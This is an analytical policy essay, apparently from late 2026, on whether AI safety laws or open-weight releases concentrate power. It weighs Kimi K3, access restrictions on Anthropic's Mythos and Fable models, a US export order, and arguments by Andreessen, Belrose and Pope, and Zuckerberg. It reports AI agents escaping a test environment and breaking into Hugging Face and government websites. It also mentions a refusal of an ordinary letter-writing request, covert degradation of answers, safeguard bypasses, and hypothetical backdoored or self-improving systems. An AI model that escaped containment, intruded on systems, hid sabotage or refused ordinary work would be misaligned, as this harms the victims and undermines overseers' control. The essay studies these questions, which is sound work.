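The strongest evidence that AI power is dispersing is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026 and then released with open weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). In a broader ranking of text models, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

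Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, ranked Moonshot third among the world's developers that month, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. It noted that Chinese developers had raised orders of magnitude less capital than the American industry. Google and Meta own far more computing capacity than Moonshot, so hardware alone does not determine who has the best model.

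Interconnects suggests that the followers benefit from their position because copying a known advance is cheaper than making a new one. Moonshot also reported that changes to the model's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computation into ability. But a developer that succeeds by following depends on a leader, and its success does not show that it could make the next advance first.

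Kimi K3 was also much weaker than the best American models in one dangerous field, hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In 41 separate hacking tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which the best models did about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, so these results reflect a difference in ability.

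A general index can therefore hide a longer lag in the abilities that worry supporters of regulation. The blogger thezvi adds in *On Kimi K3* that the model's provisional score on Epoch AI's index fit the existing trend line for Chinese models. Kimi K3 was thus a sign that Chinese developers were keeping up, and perhaps not the sudden leap it seemed to be in July.

### Amodei's claim about scaling

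In August 2026, Amodei answered Sacks's charge of regulatory capture by arguing that AI tends to concentrate power regardless of the law. He attributed this to scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers put more resources into them. According to Ma, he considered open weights only a little better than closed ones in this respect, because they shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity.

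His argument depends on the difference between having a model and running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and copying them costs almost nothing. But if each parameter takes up half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip per hour, that is about $315,000 a year. A university could afford one such cluster, which could serve many people at once. A company with 1.8 million chips could run 100,000 such clusters.

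The university and the company would have identical models, but the company could get 100,000 times as much work out of its copies. This matters a great deal for tasks where more attempts bring more results, such as searching software for security flaws or testing ideas for new drugs, but hardly at all for a task like drafting a contract. Training a successor also takes hardware. Interconnects reports that Moonshot's researchers were shocked by its author's joke that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand advanced chips to work with.

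Moonshot's difficulties support Amodei. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted in the article, explained that publishing the weights avoids this problem because other companies can then offer the model on their own hardware. Some of the customers Moonshot cannot serve will presumably go to companies that own many chips.

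Even so, open weights make power less concentrated, because people who rent an open model can choose among hosts. The owners of chips would be powerful, but they would limit one another's power more than customers can limit a single developer's.

Amodei's diagnosis also fits poorly with one of his remedies. If power goes to whoever has the chips, the tighter export controls he wants would increase the share of power held in the United States and by companies like his own.

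### Why cheaper models might catch up

Having the most chips would matter less if each additional chip improved a model less than the one before. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that this will happen. They compare a leading developer whose budget grows 3.57-fold every year with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on each new model.

They measure quality by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Lower is better. Earlier research on scaling gives them the formula

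L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is the training computation in FLOP. The 1.7 is a floor that no model can get below, because human writing is partly unpredictable. As computation grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, and every model approaches the same floor.

Both developers benefit from progress that they do not have to pay for. Chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms make a given amount of computation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective computation therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. If both start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 FLOP, the formula gives these results:

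| Years | Leader's budget | Meek model's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years and then declines, even though the leader is spending 340,000 times as much as its rival by the tenth year. With an older version of the scaling formula, the advantage peaks after about ten years.

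Some measurements fit this pattern. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Grok 4 did six months earlier, and it used an estimated 86 times less training computation. Grok 4 may be unusually inefficient, since GPT-5 outscored both models with about a seventh of Grok 4's computation. Gundlach and colleagues also found that, on a test of general knowledge, models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best models at any price. When they compared models by size instead, the results were inconclusive.

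The forecast's most fragile assumption may be that everyone gets the same algorithms. If the leader kept all its improvements secret and the meek developer gained only from cheaper chips, the difference after ten years would be 0.49 instead of 0.09. In practice, ideas do spread. Interconnects traces part of Kimi K3's design to research that academics had helped develop since 2024. But leading developers publish less than they used to, and a company whose AI systems improve its algorithms could pull ahead without buying more chips.

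The formula also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure what happens when models learn from data they generate themselves or from practising tasks, which is how frontier models now gain much of their skill. Such skills may have no nearby limit, so the leader could keep improving at things its rivals cannot do at all.

A small difference in loss can also mean a large difference in power. Very few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, so a model that cannot add has only slightly higher loss on average. In a contest, a slightly better player may win nearly every time, and an opponent with more computation can search for situations that the other has never met. Two AI systems that write equally good letters might therefore be badly mismatched in a cyberattack or on a stock exchange. The result also concerns only how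 good each model is, not how many copies its owner can run, so it does not counter that part of Amodei's argument.

If the assumptions hold, both sides of the regulation debate have a problem. Limits on training computation would not keep dangerous abilities scarce for long, and Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about licensing. Advocates of open weights, meanwhile, would have less reason to fear that a few companies will keep control permanently. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that individuals could gain access to abilities such as designing biological weapons.

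### Sacks's two accounts of the market

In August 2025, Sacks thought competition was working. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes him as saying that five major American companies were "vigorously competing" and that the country had so far avoided a monopoly that would give all power to a single entity. He expected open models to offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He thought people who feared that one AI system would dominate the world had been wrong. But in 2026 he warned that Anthropic could become the strongest monopoly in history.

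The two statements are consistent, because markets change and Sacks had said that this one might. But the second is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety law concentrates AI. The state laws adopted in the intervening year were mainly about disclosure, and the federal government's most forceful actions were against Anthropic itself. A monopoly must therefore have seemed possible to Sacks mostly for reasons other than safety law.

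The most likely cause is that a company with the best model earns more, which lets it sign larger contracts for chips and train a better one. It may also use its own models to speed up its research. Sacks could reply that Anthropic won its lead through market competition and wants regulation to make that lead permanent. That position is coherent and fits Stigler's theory. But it means that rejecting safety rules would not remove the threat, so someone who holds it also needs a policy, such as stronger competition law, for a monopoly that arises without those rules.

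By late November the market did not look much like a monopoly. Parekh described two companies in the lead, Anthropic and OpenAI, with similar revenue and the same score on a leading index of model ability. That was fewer than the five leaders Sacks counted in 2025, but several other American and Chinese companies were only months behind.

### Meta's changes of course

Sacks and many other critics see open weights as the protection against monopoly. But developers who are free to publish their weights may choose not to, and Meta has changed its position on publishing twice.

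Meta helped popularise open-weight language models with LLaMA in 2023. In 2024 Zuckerberg explained that publishing weights did not hurt Meta's revenue, because the company did not depend on selling access to its models, as Nolan recalls. He added that a big enough change in what models could do might make publishing their weights unsafe. In July 2025 he began to call for care about what to release. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, Epoch AI listed it as available only through a programming interface. In August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*.

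American safety law does not explain either change. President Trump had revoked the federal reporting order six months before Zuckerberg expressed caution, and SB 53 applies the same rules to open and closed models. Meta may have worried about future rules, and Zuckerberg did give safety as a reason for holding back. But the company was also rebuilding its AI division at great expense, and weights that anyone can download help competitors too. Meta returned to open releases once the new division was running, just after the open model Kimi K3 had attracted a lot of attention.

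Chinese developers also have commercial reasons. Interconnects argues that they first published weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from American programmers. Alibaba used to keep its largest models for its own cloud customers, and announced an open release of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 only in the week after Kimi K3 appeared. China's president, Xi Jinping, endorsed open-source AI that month, which makes a sudden reversal less likely. But a company that has won its customers may see less reason to give away its best model.

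A downloaded model falls months behind the frontier unless a newer one replaces it, so people who use open weights depend on at least one well-funded developer choosing to publish the next model.

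## Cases in which developers and governments restricted access

The owner of a closed model decides who may use it. In 2026, several such decisions caused public disputes, and governments also restricted access. These cases bear on the critics' argument in three ways. If the power to restrict access came from ownership or older laws, then safety statutes (laws passed to prevent AI disasters) are not the main route to control of AI. If those who restricted access cited safety, the critics are right that talk of safety can be used to justify control. And if open weights would not have changed the outcome, they protect people less than their advocates believe.

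### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which would be as useful to attackers as to defenders. The company gave access, for cybersecurity only, to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

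No law required Anthropic to restrict access, and neither did its own safety policy, according to a footnote in the system card. As the model's owner, Anthropic chose who received access, and an organisation it left out had no regulator to appeal to. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

The White House came closest to being an outside check. In late April it opposed Anthropic's plan to raise the number of organisations with access to its Mythos model to about 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Officials were worried about security, and also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without slowing the government's own use. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that Anthropic denied computing power was a constraint.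 The government was therefore judging who else should have the model while competing with them to use it. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

If Anthropic had published the weights, every software maintainer and every attacker would have had the model at once. Willison, who was not among the partners, thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. An equally capable open model from a rival would have made Anthropic's choice of partners matter less, but none existed. Even in October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

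In April, Anthropic investigated a report that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos despite the restriction. Anthropic also limited the later Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. If a user asked for help with hacking or dangerous biology, the company passed the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. Fable would still answer requests for help with building frontier language models, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user, for example by altering the request or adjusting the model's internal workings.

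*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for the limits in full. The company feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It said its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Safety and commercial reasons both support the same policy, so outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the episode greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate danger to justify monopolistic behaviour (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

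The security argument for secrecy was that someone trying to get around a safeguard can learn from each visible refusal and adjust the next attempt. But honest users cannot report mistaken refusals they don't know about. Safety researchers often do work that resembles building a model, and some hesitated to use Fable because they could not tell whether its help was being limited. Another objection in the essay is that Anthropic did not use secrecy against hacking, where the danger seemed greater and the same security argument would apply.

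After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and announced the day after the launch that it would stop restricting access secretly. It now tells users when it passes their requests to Opus 4.8, but it still passes them on. Willison (2026) wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

Critics knew about the policy only because Anthropic had described it in a 319-page document. A law requiring developers to disclose such limits would have made outside scrutiny more dependable. Open weights would have helped the affected researchers more directly, because a developer can't single out users who run their own copies of a model, though it can build in a weakness before publishing the weights. However, researchers who chose an open-weight model in June would have had to accept a less capable one.

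### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, closed American models refused to help Hugging Face respond, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. This is the critics' strongest example from that year, because safeguards meant to stop attacks hindered a victim's response, while a model that no American company controlled was available to help.

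A request to study an attack can look much like a request to prepare one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, including attempts to find flaws for defensive purposes, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A developer could instead verify organisations in advance and give them fuller access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But this helps victims of an attack only if they were approved beforehand, and the developer decides whom to approve.

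The open model helped with the response, but it could not have prevented the attack. The failure happened inside OpenAI, which owned the agents and was responsible for containing them. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks afterwards, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, Kahn reported. No safety regulator had the power to order this pause or decide when it should end.

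### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to let the military use its models without conditions. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told the whole government to stop using its technology. Anthropic went to court.

The government invoked national security rather than claiming that Anthropic's models were too capable to be safe. It used a power that Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered legally dubious in this case. By mid-April, officials were negotiating to use Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Later that month, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label. These efforts weakened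 the government's argument, because if the company had been a serious security risk, officials would hardly have sought its most powerful model.

If Anthropic had published its models' weights, the Pentagon could have run the models without asking the company or accepting any conditions. This would have ended Anthropic's power over the military, but it would also have removed one obstacle to AI surveillance of the public, which advocates of open weights might not like. Whether that outcome is good depends on whether courts and legislators can restrain the military themselves.

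### The June order on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

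The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said this enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that each could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report.

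The company did that testing itself, but if its result was right, the order did not keep that technique from anyone. An official gave Axios' *Scoop* (2026) a broader reason for the order, saying the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own defences. This is a better argument because it concerns everything the models could do rather than one borderline result, but it is harder for anyone outside the government to check.

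The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from all countries. The department also had to treat use of the model as an export, although export rules usually concern handing over the technology itself, such as source code, and a Fable user receives only answers. Rozenshtein thought the authority was plausible, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, presumably because existing law did not clearly cover it.

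Few people could check the decision in time. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could restore the controls if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for testing. These terms resemble the conditions of a licence, except that no legislature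 had debated them and they bound only one company.

The order to Anthropic may have been partly a punishment. Hegseth celebrated it, and Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. But officials soon asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and the company complied. This suggests that officials had a wider concern about capable models, although OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, received a request rather than an order.

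Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that lets developers choose whether to show new models to the government before release. According to Axios, Sacks feared regulatory capture and made sure the order did not create a licensing system. Yet when a member of Congress asked what would happen if the next company did not cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models. A developer that saw Anthropic lose its newest product overnight will probably not consider the programme entirely voluntary.

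Supporters of regulation blamed the lack of a proper statute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because the government had acted after release and without agreed tests or thresholds. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested that without broader safety rules, officials might only be able to issue private orders to single companies. Axios' *Scoop* (27 June 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for a fixed review process. Critics can answer that officials who misuse export law would also misuse a safety law.

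If Fable's weights had been public, the order would have achieved very little, because nobody could have switched off the copies and export rules exempt software that is already widely available. Foreign customers had good reason to want the protection of public weights. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch", and Kahn reported that Britain began to study how losing access to American models would affect it. Weaker open models gave foreign customers a partial substitute.

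But because Anthropic controlled Fable, it could also train and add a new filter. The filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic could not have added it to copies on other people's computers. Open weights would have protected users from a mistaken order but left everyone exposed if the government had been right about the danger.

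### Chinese models and two governments

A month later, officials in Washington considered the opposite restriction, keeping Chinese open-weight models out of the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios pointed out that American models did not yet have detailed safety standards. Officials also complained about distillation, so the debate involved intellectual property and trade as well as safety.

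Talk of a ban is weaker evidence than a ban, but it shows that the government could look outside safety law for the power to impose one. The *Harvard Law Review* essay mentions an emergency order on technology from foreign adversaries. The order was designed for imports, so it fitted the June case badly but would suit a ban on Chinese models better. The law behind the order might be an obstacle because it protects "informational materials", and a developer could argue that published weights qualify.

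A ban would not remove copies Americans had already downloaded. It would mainly stop law-abiding companies, including those in Hugging Face's position, from using them. The most useful protection would be a good supply of American open-weight models, because the government could not exclude them as foreign products. In early December, the best American open-weight model still trailed the best Chinese one.

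On 16 October, China's government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims and said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order in June, by contrast, cut off use of a model that stayed on Anthropic's computers.

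The draft sensibly exempts technology that developers have already made public, since no government could recall it. Future open-source exports would still need a license, though the process would be simplified, so Chinese officials could gain influence over whether the next Kimi model is released abroad. People who rely on Chinese open weights to escape the control of American companies may come to depend on the Chinese government instead.

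### The September commitment

In September the US government chose to leave control with the companies. At a White House lunch on the 29th, Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary, the commitment encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg explained would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its promise.

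The commitment does not restrict anyone's access to a model, but it concerns who checks the developers. That month, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. OpenAI had also learned in August that an agent had broken into the website of Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

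An auditor who reports only to the board cannot warn the public in such cases. A disclosure law would do more to warn the public, without giving officials the power to choose which companies may compete. The commitment is closer to the weak regulation that experts in Wei's study of industry influence feared than to the licensing that Marc Andreessen predicted. Publicly releasing more model weights would have helped outsiders examine the published models, but would not have revealed what happened in OpenAI's unpublished experiments.

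### Comparing the cases

| Case | Source of the power | Was safety the stated reason? | Would wider open-weight release have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Ownership | Yes | Yes, for defenders and attackers alike |
| Hidden limits on Fable 5 | Ownership and terms of service | Yes, along with a ban on competing models | Yes, for researchers who could accept a weaker model |
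| Refusals after the Hugging Face attack | Ownership | Yes, if the refusals came from safeguards against hacking | It did, because an open model was available |
| Pentagon dispute | Procurement law and presidential orders | No, national security | Yes, the military could have ignored Anthropic's conditions |
| June order | Export law | Yes, as part of national security | Yes, nobody could have withdrawn the models |
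| Possible US ban on Chinese models | Probably trade or emergency law | Partly | Only if good American open models were available |
| China's draft controls | Export law | Partly | Yes for models already public, less for future ones |
| September commitment | None, since it is voluntary | Yes | Hardly |

In all eight cases, developers or governments restricted access without using a safety statute. Developers only had to own the model, and governments used laws written for military suppliers and exports. This is evidence against the claim that safety statutes are the main route to control of AI, but it is weaker than it appears, because the United States had no safety statute that officials could have used, or abused, to block a model. The cases show that control can become concentrated without such a statute, but they do not show that the statute would be harmless.

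The cases give more support to the critics' warning about safety language. Safety was at least part of the stated reason in every case except the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic and the Commerce Department did have a real danger to worry about, since British and American government testers found in July that the best American models were far ahead of Kimi K3 at hacking. The warning is most convincing for the hidden limits on Fable and the June order, because in both cases whoever made the decision also judged the danger and did not have to convince anyone independent before acting.

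These cases cannot show how often developers and governments restrict access, because they became known through the public disputes they caused. Anthropic was at the centre of four of those disputes. News outlets do not report when a company quietly gives a university access to its model or when an official decides not to send a letter. The most effective restrictions may also be the hardest to find, since Anthropic's hidden limits would have attracted little attention if the company had not described them.

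A safety statute such as the FRONTIER Act could have made the June order harder to abuse, because a technique that exposed a few minor flaws would probably not have met the Act's standard of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Secretary could still have used export law, which has no such requirement. For a new statute to restrain the government, Congress would also have to limit the older powers that officials used in 2026, since otherwise the statute would give them an additional power.

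## Whether the position is consistent

Nobody contradicts themselves by distrusting both a future safety regulator and the older laws that officials used in 2026. But many critics go further. They hold that safety rules are the likeliest way for a few people to gain control of advanced AI, and that wide distribution is the remedy. This position needs three assumptions:

- AI will be powerful enough for whoever controls it to dominate other people.
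- AI will obey whoever controls it.
- Safety rules make it more likely that only a few people control it.

The main danger depends on how powerful and how obedient AI turns out to be.

| | AI obeys whoever runs it | AI often pursues aims that nobody gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI matters about as much as search engines do | Concentration is an ordinary problem for competition law | Faulty products harm customers, who can sue |
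| AI can do most of the work of armies, laboratories and governments | A few controllers could dominate everyone, and lone criminals could do enormous damage | Nobody is really in control, whether AI has few owners or many |

The critics fear a world in which AI is both powerful and obedient. In that world a terrorist's copy would be powerful and obedient too, so the critics cannot consistently dismiss the risk of bioweapons on the grounds that AI is mere software while opposing licensing on the grounds that AI could let whoever controls it dominate the world.

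### Andreessen's tool and his "control layer"

Andreessen describes AI as a computer program that people own and control like any other, with no goals and no more chance of coming alive than a toaster. In the same essay, he predicts that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". Gordon (2023) highlighted that phrase in *Fortune* the day after the essay appeared, in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, complained that its description of AI changes every couple of pages.

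The two descriptions are compatible. A nuclear missile has no goals either, but it matters a great deal who can launch it. If a control layer for everything always obeyed its owner, the owner would have enormous power, which is a good reason to worry about concentration.

But Andreessen does not worry much about private owners. He expects the profit motive to bring AI to everyone, much as Tesla moved from sports cars to cheaper models. This is a reasonable prediction about price, but it does not address control. Unlike a car buyer, who can drive anywhere, someone who rents a control layer can do only what its owner permits. The owner could rent it to all eight billion people and still decide what it refuses to do and whom it favours. Andreessen would stop companies from capturing regulators, but he proposes no remedy for a company that comes to dominate without the state's help.

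Andreessen also fears that a small group of "partisan social engineers" will decide what AI may say. Gordon points out that Andreessen gave no specific example of such censorship in AI, and that OpenAI stops ChatGPT from answering some requests. Most of the people who write these limits work for the companies that Andreessen wants to see build AI as fast as they can. Open-weight models would let users avoid the limits, but only while good ones are available.

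He also applies his standard of evidence unevenly. He calls the fear of AI catastrophe unscientific because nobody has said what would disprove it. That is a fair demand, but nobody has said what would disprove his forecast of a control layer either. If judgement and current trends are enough to support his forecast of unprecedented power, he needs a better reason to dismiss the fear of catastrophe.

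Andreessen writes that AI is made of mathematics and code, and will be everywhere "like air", so only a totalitarian state could stop it spreading. Yet he wants the West to achieve absolute global dominance in AI, including inside China. These positions are also in tension, because if AI spreads like air, no country can dominate it for long. He could answer that models spread while chips and successful products stay scarce, but then Amodei's objection applies, because publishing weights does not redistribute chips.

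### Whether AI is easy to control

Andreessen asserts that people will control AI but doesn't argue for it. Two AI researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, made the argument in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". They argue that a developer can inspect and change every number in a model, reward exactly the behaviour it wants, and test the same copy in as many invented situations as it likes, whereas an employer cannot see inside a worker's brain, adjust it, or rerun the same job interview a thousand times.

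Belrose and Pope argued that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, is itself a method of control because the user is steering the model. They therefore did not accept jailbreaks as evidence against their view. According to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a response by the researcher Steven Byrnes, they put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%, while Byrnes is much more pessimistic.

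Even a 1% risk is a strong reason to consider precautions. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, and a rule that cut the risk by a tenth would save eight million lives on average. The point about jailbreaks also supports those who fear misuse, because if whoever gave the model its latest instructions controls it, a criminal can control it as easily as a developer can.

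Events since 2023 count against the word "easy". OpenAI could inspect every number in its models and reset them at will, and its agents still escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Access to the numbers is different from understanding them. Belrose and Pope could reply, perhaps rightly, that better training will correct such behaviour. But the critics' position requires developers to achieve control in practice, while racing one another.

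If Belrose and Pope are right, AI is less likely to seize power by itself but more useful to a person who wants to seize it. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom may refuse an order. Obedient AI could replace them. Pope drew a similar conclusion in 2023, warning that controllable AI would favour governments and rich companies. Someone who takes this view can consistently fear concentration of power more than runaway AI. They still have to explain what would stop criminals who have obedient AI of their own.

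### Mass adoption as evidence of alignment

In the essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg expects the market to show whether AI obeys. He reasons that people will not trust a personal agent with sensitive tasks if it works against them. He concludes that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests.

Customers do notice some failures. Zuckerberg describes a model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. People will stop using an agent that often refuses such requests. But they cannot judge what they do not see, and they may keep using a product that harms them, as smokers do. They may also adopt an agent because it is free, or because their competitors have one.

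Rare failures would be especially hard to notice. Suppose a billion people each give their agents ten tasks a day, and an agent secretly works against its user once in every ten million tasks. This would happen 1,000 times a day worldwide, but the average user would experience it only once every 2,700 years. Almost everyone would truthfully report that their agent was reliable.

Someone could also hide a failure on purpose. A chief executive might train a model to serve its users faithfully until a particular moment and then serve him instead. Mass adoption would not reveal this in advance and would put the model in a better position to do harm. Independent tests for such behaviour could reveal some of it, though a capable model might recognise that it was being tested. Zuckerberg's evidence would also come too late, because he proposes to find out whether the agents are safe by giving them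 to billions of people.

Zuckerberg's definition of alignment creates a separate difficulty. He wants agents to share their user's goals, not the company's, within "important legal and safety boundaries". Those boundaries matter as much as obedience to the user, because an obedient agent could help its user defraud someone else. If Meta runs the agents, it decides how to enforce the boundaries and so keeps some of the central control that he criticises in other developers.

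He is right that no single AI could please everyone, because people disagree about how to live. This is a good argument against letting one system govern the world, but a weaker one against requiring all systems to meet a minimum standard, because people who disagree about school tests can agree that an AI should not kill them or evade being switched off.

### When many agents can check one another

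Zuckerberg would answer the fear of AI takeover by pointing to competition among many agents. If many people and businesses have agents with different goals, he expects the agents to keep one another in check, as people do in an economy. This protects humanity only if most of the agents serve their users, because agents can compete with one another and still harm people, as rival fishing fleets harm fish.

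The agents' failures also have to be independent. Suppose a dangerous system can succeed only if five others fail to resist it, and each of the five has a 10% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the five are copies of one model with the same flaw, the chance may be close to 10%. A billion Meta agents could therefore provide much less protection than a billion agents whose failures are independent.

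In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg partly allows for this, because he thinks the balance would be better with several frontier developers whose models have different values. That would help if the models differed, but they may not, because developers use similar methods and data, and distillation can pass one model's behavior to another. Distributing a few models widely lets more users object to a flaw, but it doesn't necessarily increase the number of systems without it.

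One advantage of publishing weights is that outside researchers can examine a model for hidden behaviour and retrain it, so the copies may gradually become less alike. But other people can use the same access to remove the behaviours that made the model safe. Which effect is larger depends on how well researchers can find hidden flaws and how many users install a corrected version.

### Zuckerberg's concession about self-improvement

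In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg concedes that an AI system able to improve itself might get at least 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. Such a system could run on a fraction of the world's computing power and still have more intelligence than everyone else combined, which endangers the idea of a balance.

A developer could need only a very small fraction of the world's computing power to overtake everyone else. If it has 2% and becomes 100 times as efficient while everyone else stays the same, it has the equivalent of 200 units of computing power against 98 for the rest of the world. Any starting share above about 1% would be enough to exceed the rest of the world combined, and several companies already have more than that.

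Zuckerberg suggests that a balance might be preserved if several developers reach self-improving AI at about the same time and check one another, although he doubts that anyone can count on superintelligence being benevolent. He prefers a second approach, in which Meta, other developers and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting the large majority of it to people's own goals.

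However, users may have most of the hardware without having most of the intelligence. Suppose these companies devote 80% of their computing power to users and 20% to self-improving systems. If the self-improving systems become 100 times as efficient and the users' systems don't improve, the self-improving systems have the equivalent of 2,000 units of computing power and the users have 80, or less than 4% of the total. Users keep their 80% share only if the companies pass on every improvement almost immediately, so wide distribution would depend on a few companies repeatedly giving up the largest advantage any of them had ever had.

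Howard's proposal to open self-improvement to everyone deals with this problem more directly. If everybody had the new methods at once, effective power would again depend on who owns computers, and that distribution is unequal but much less extreme. His proposal is far more dangerous if self-improving systems do not obey, because many people would then be running them and no one could stop them all.

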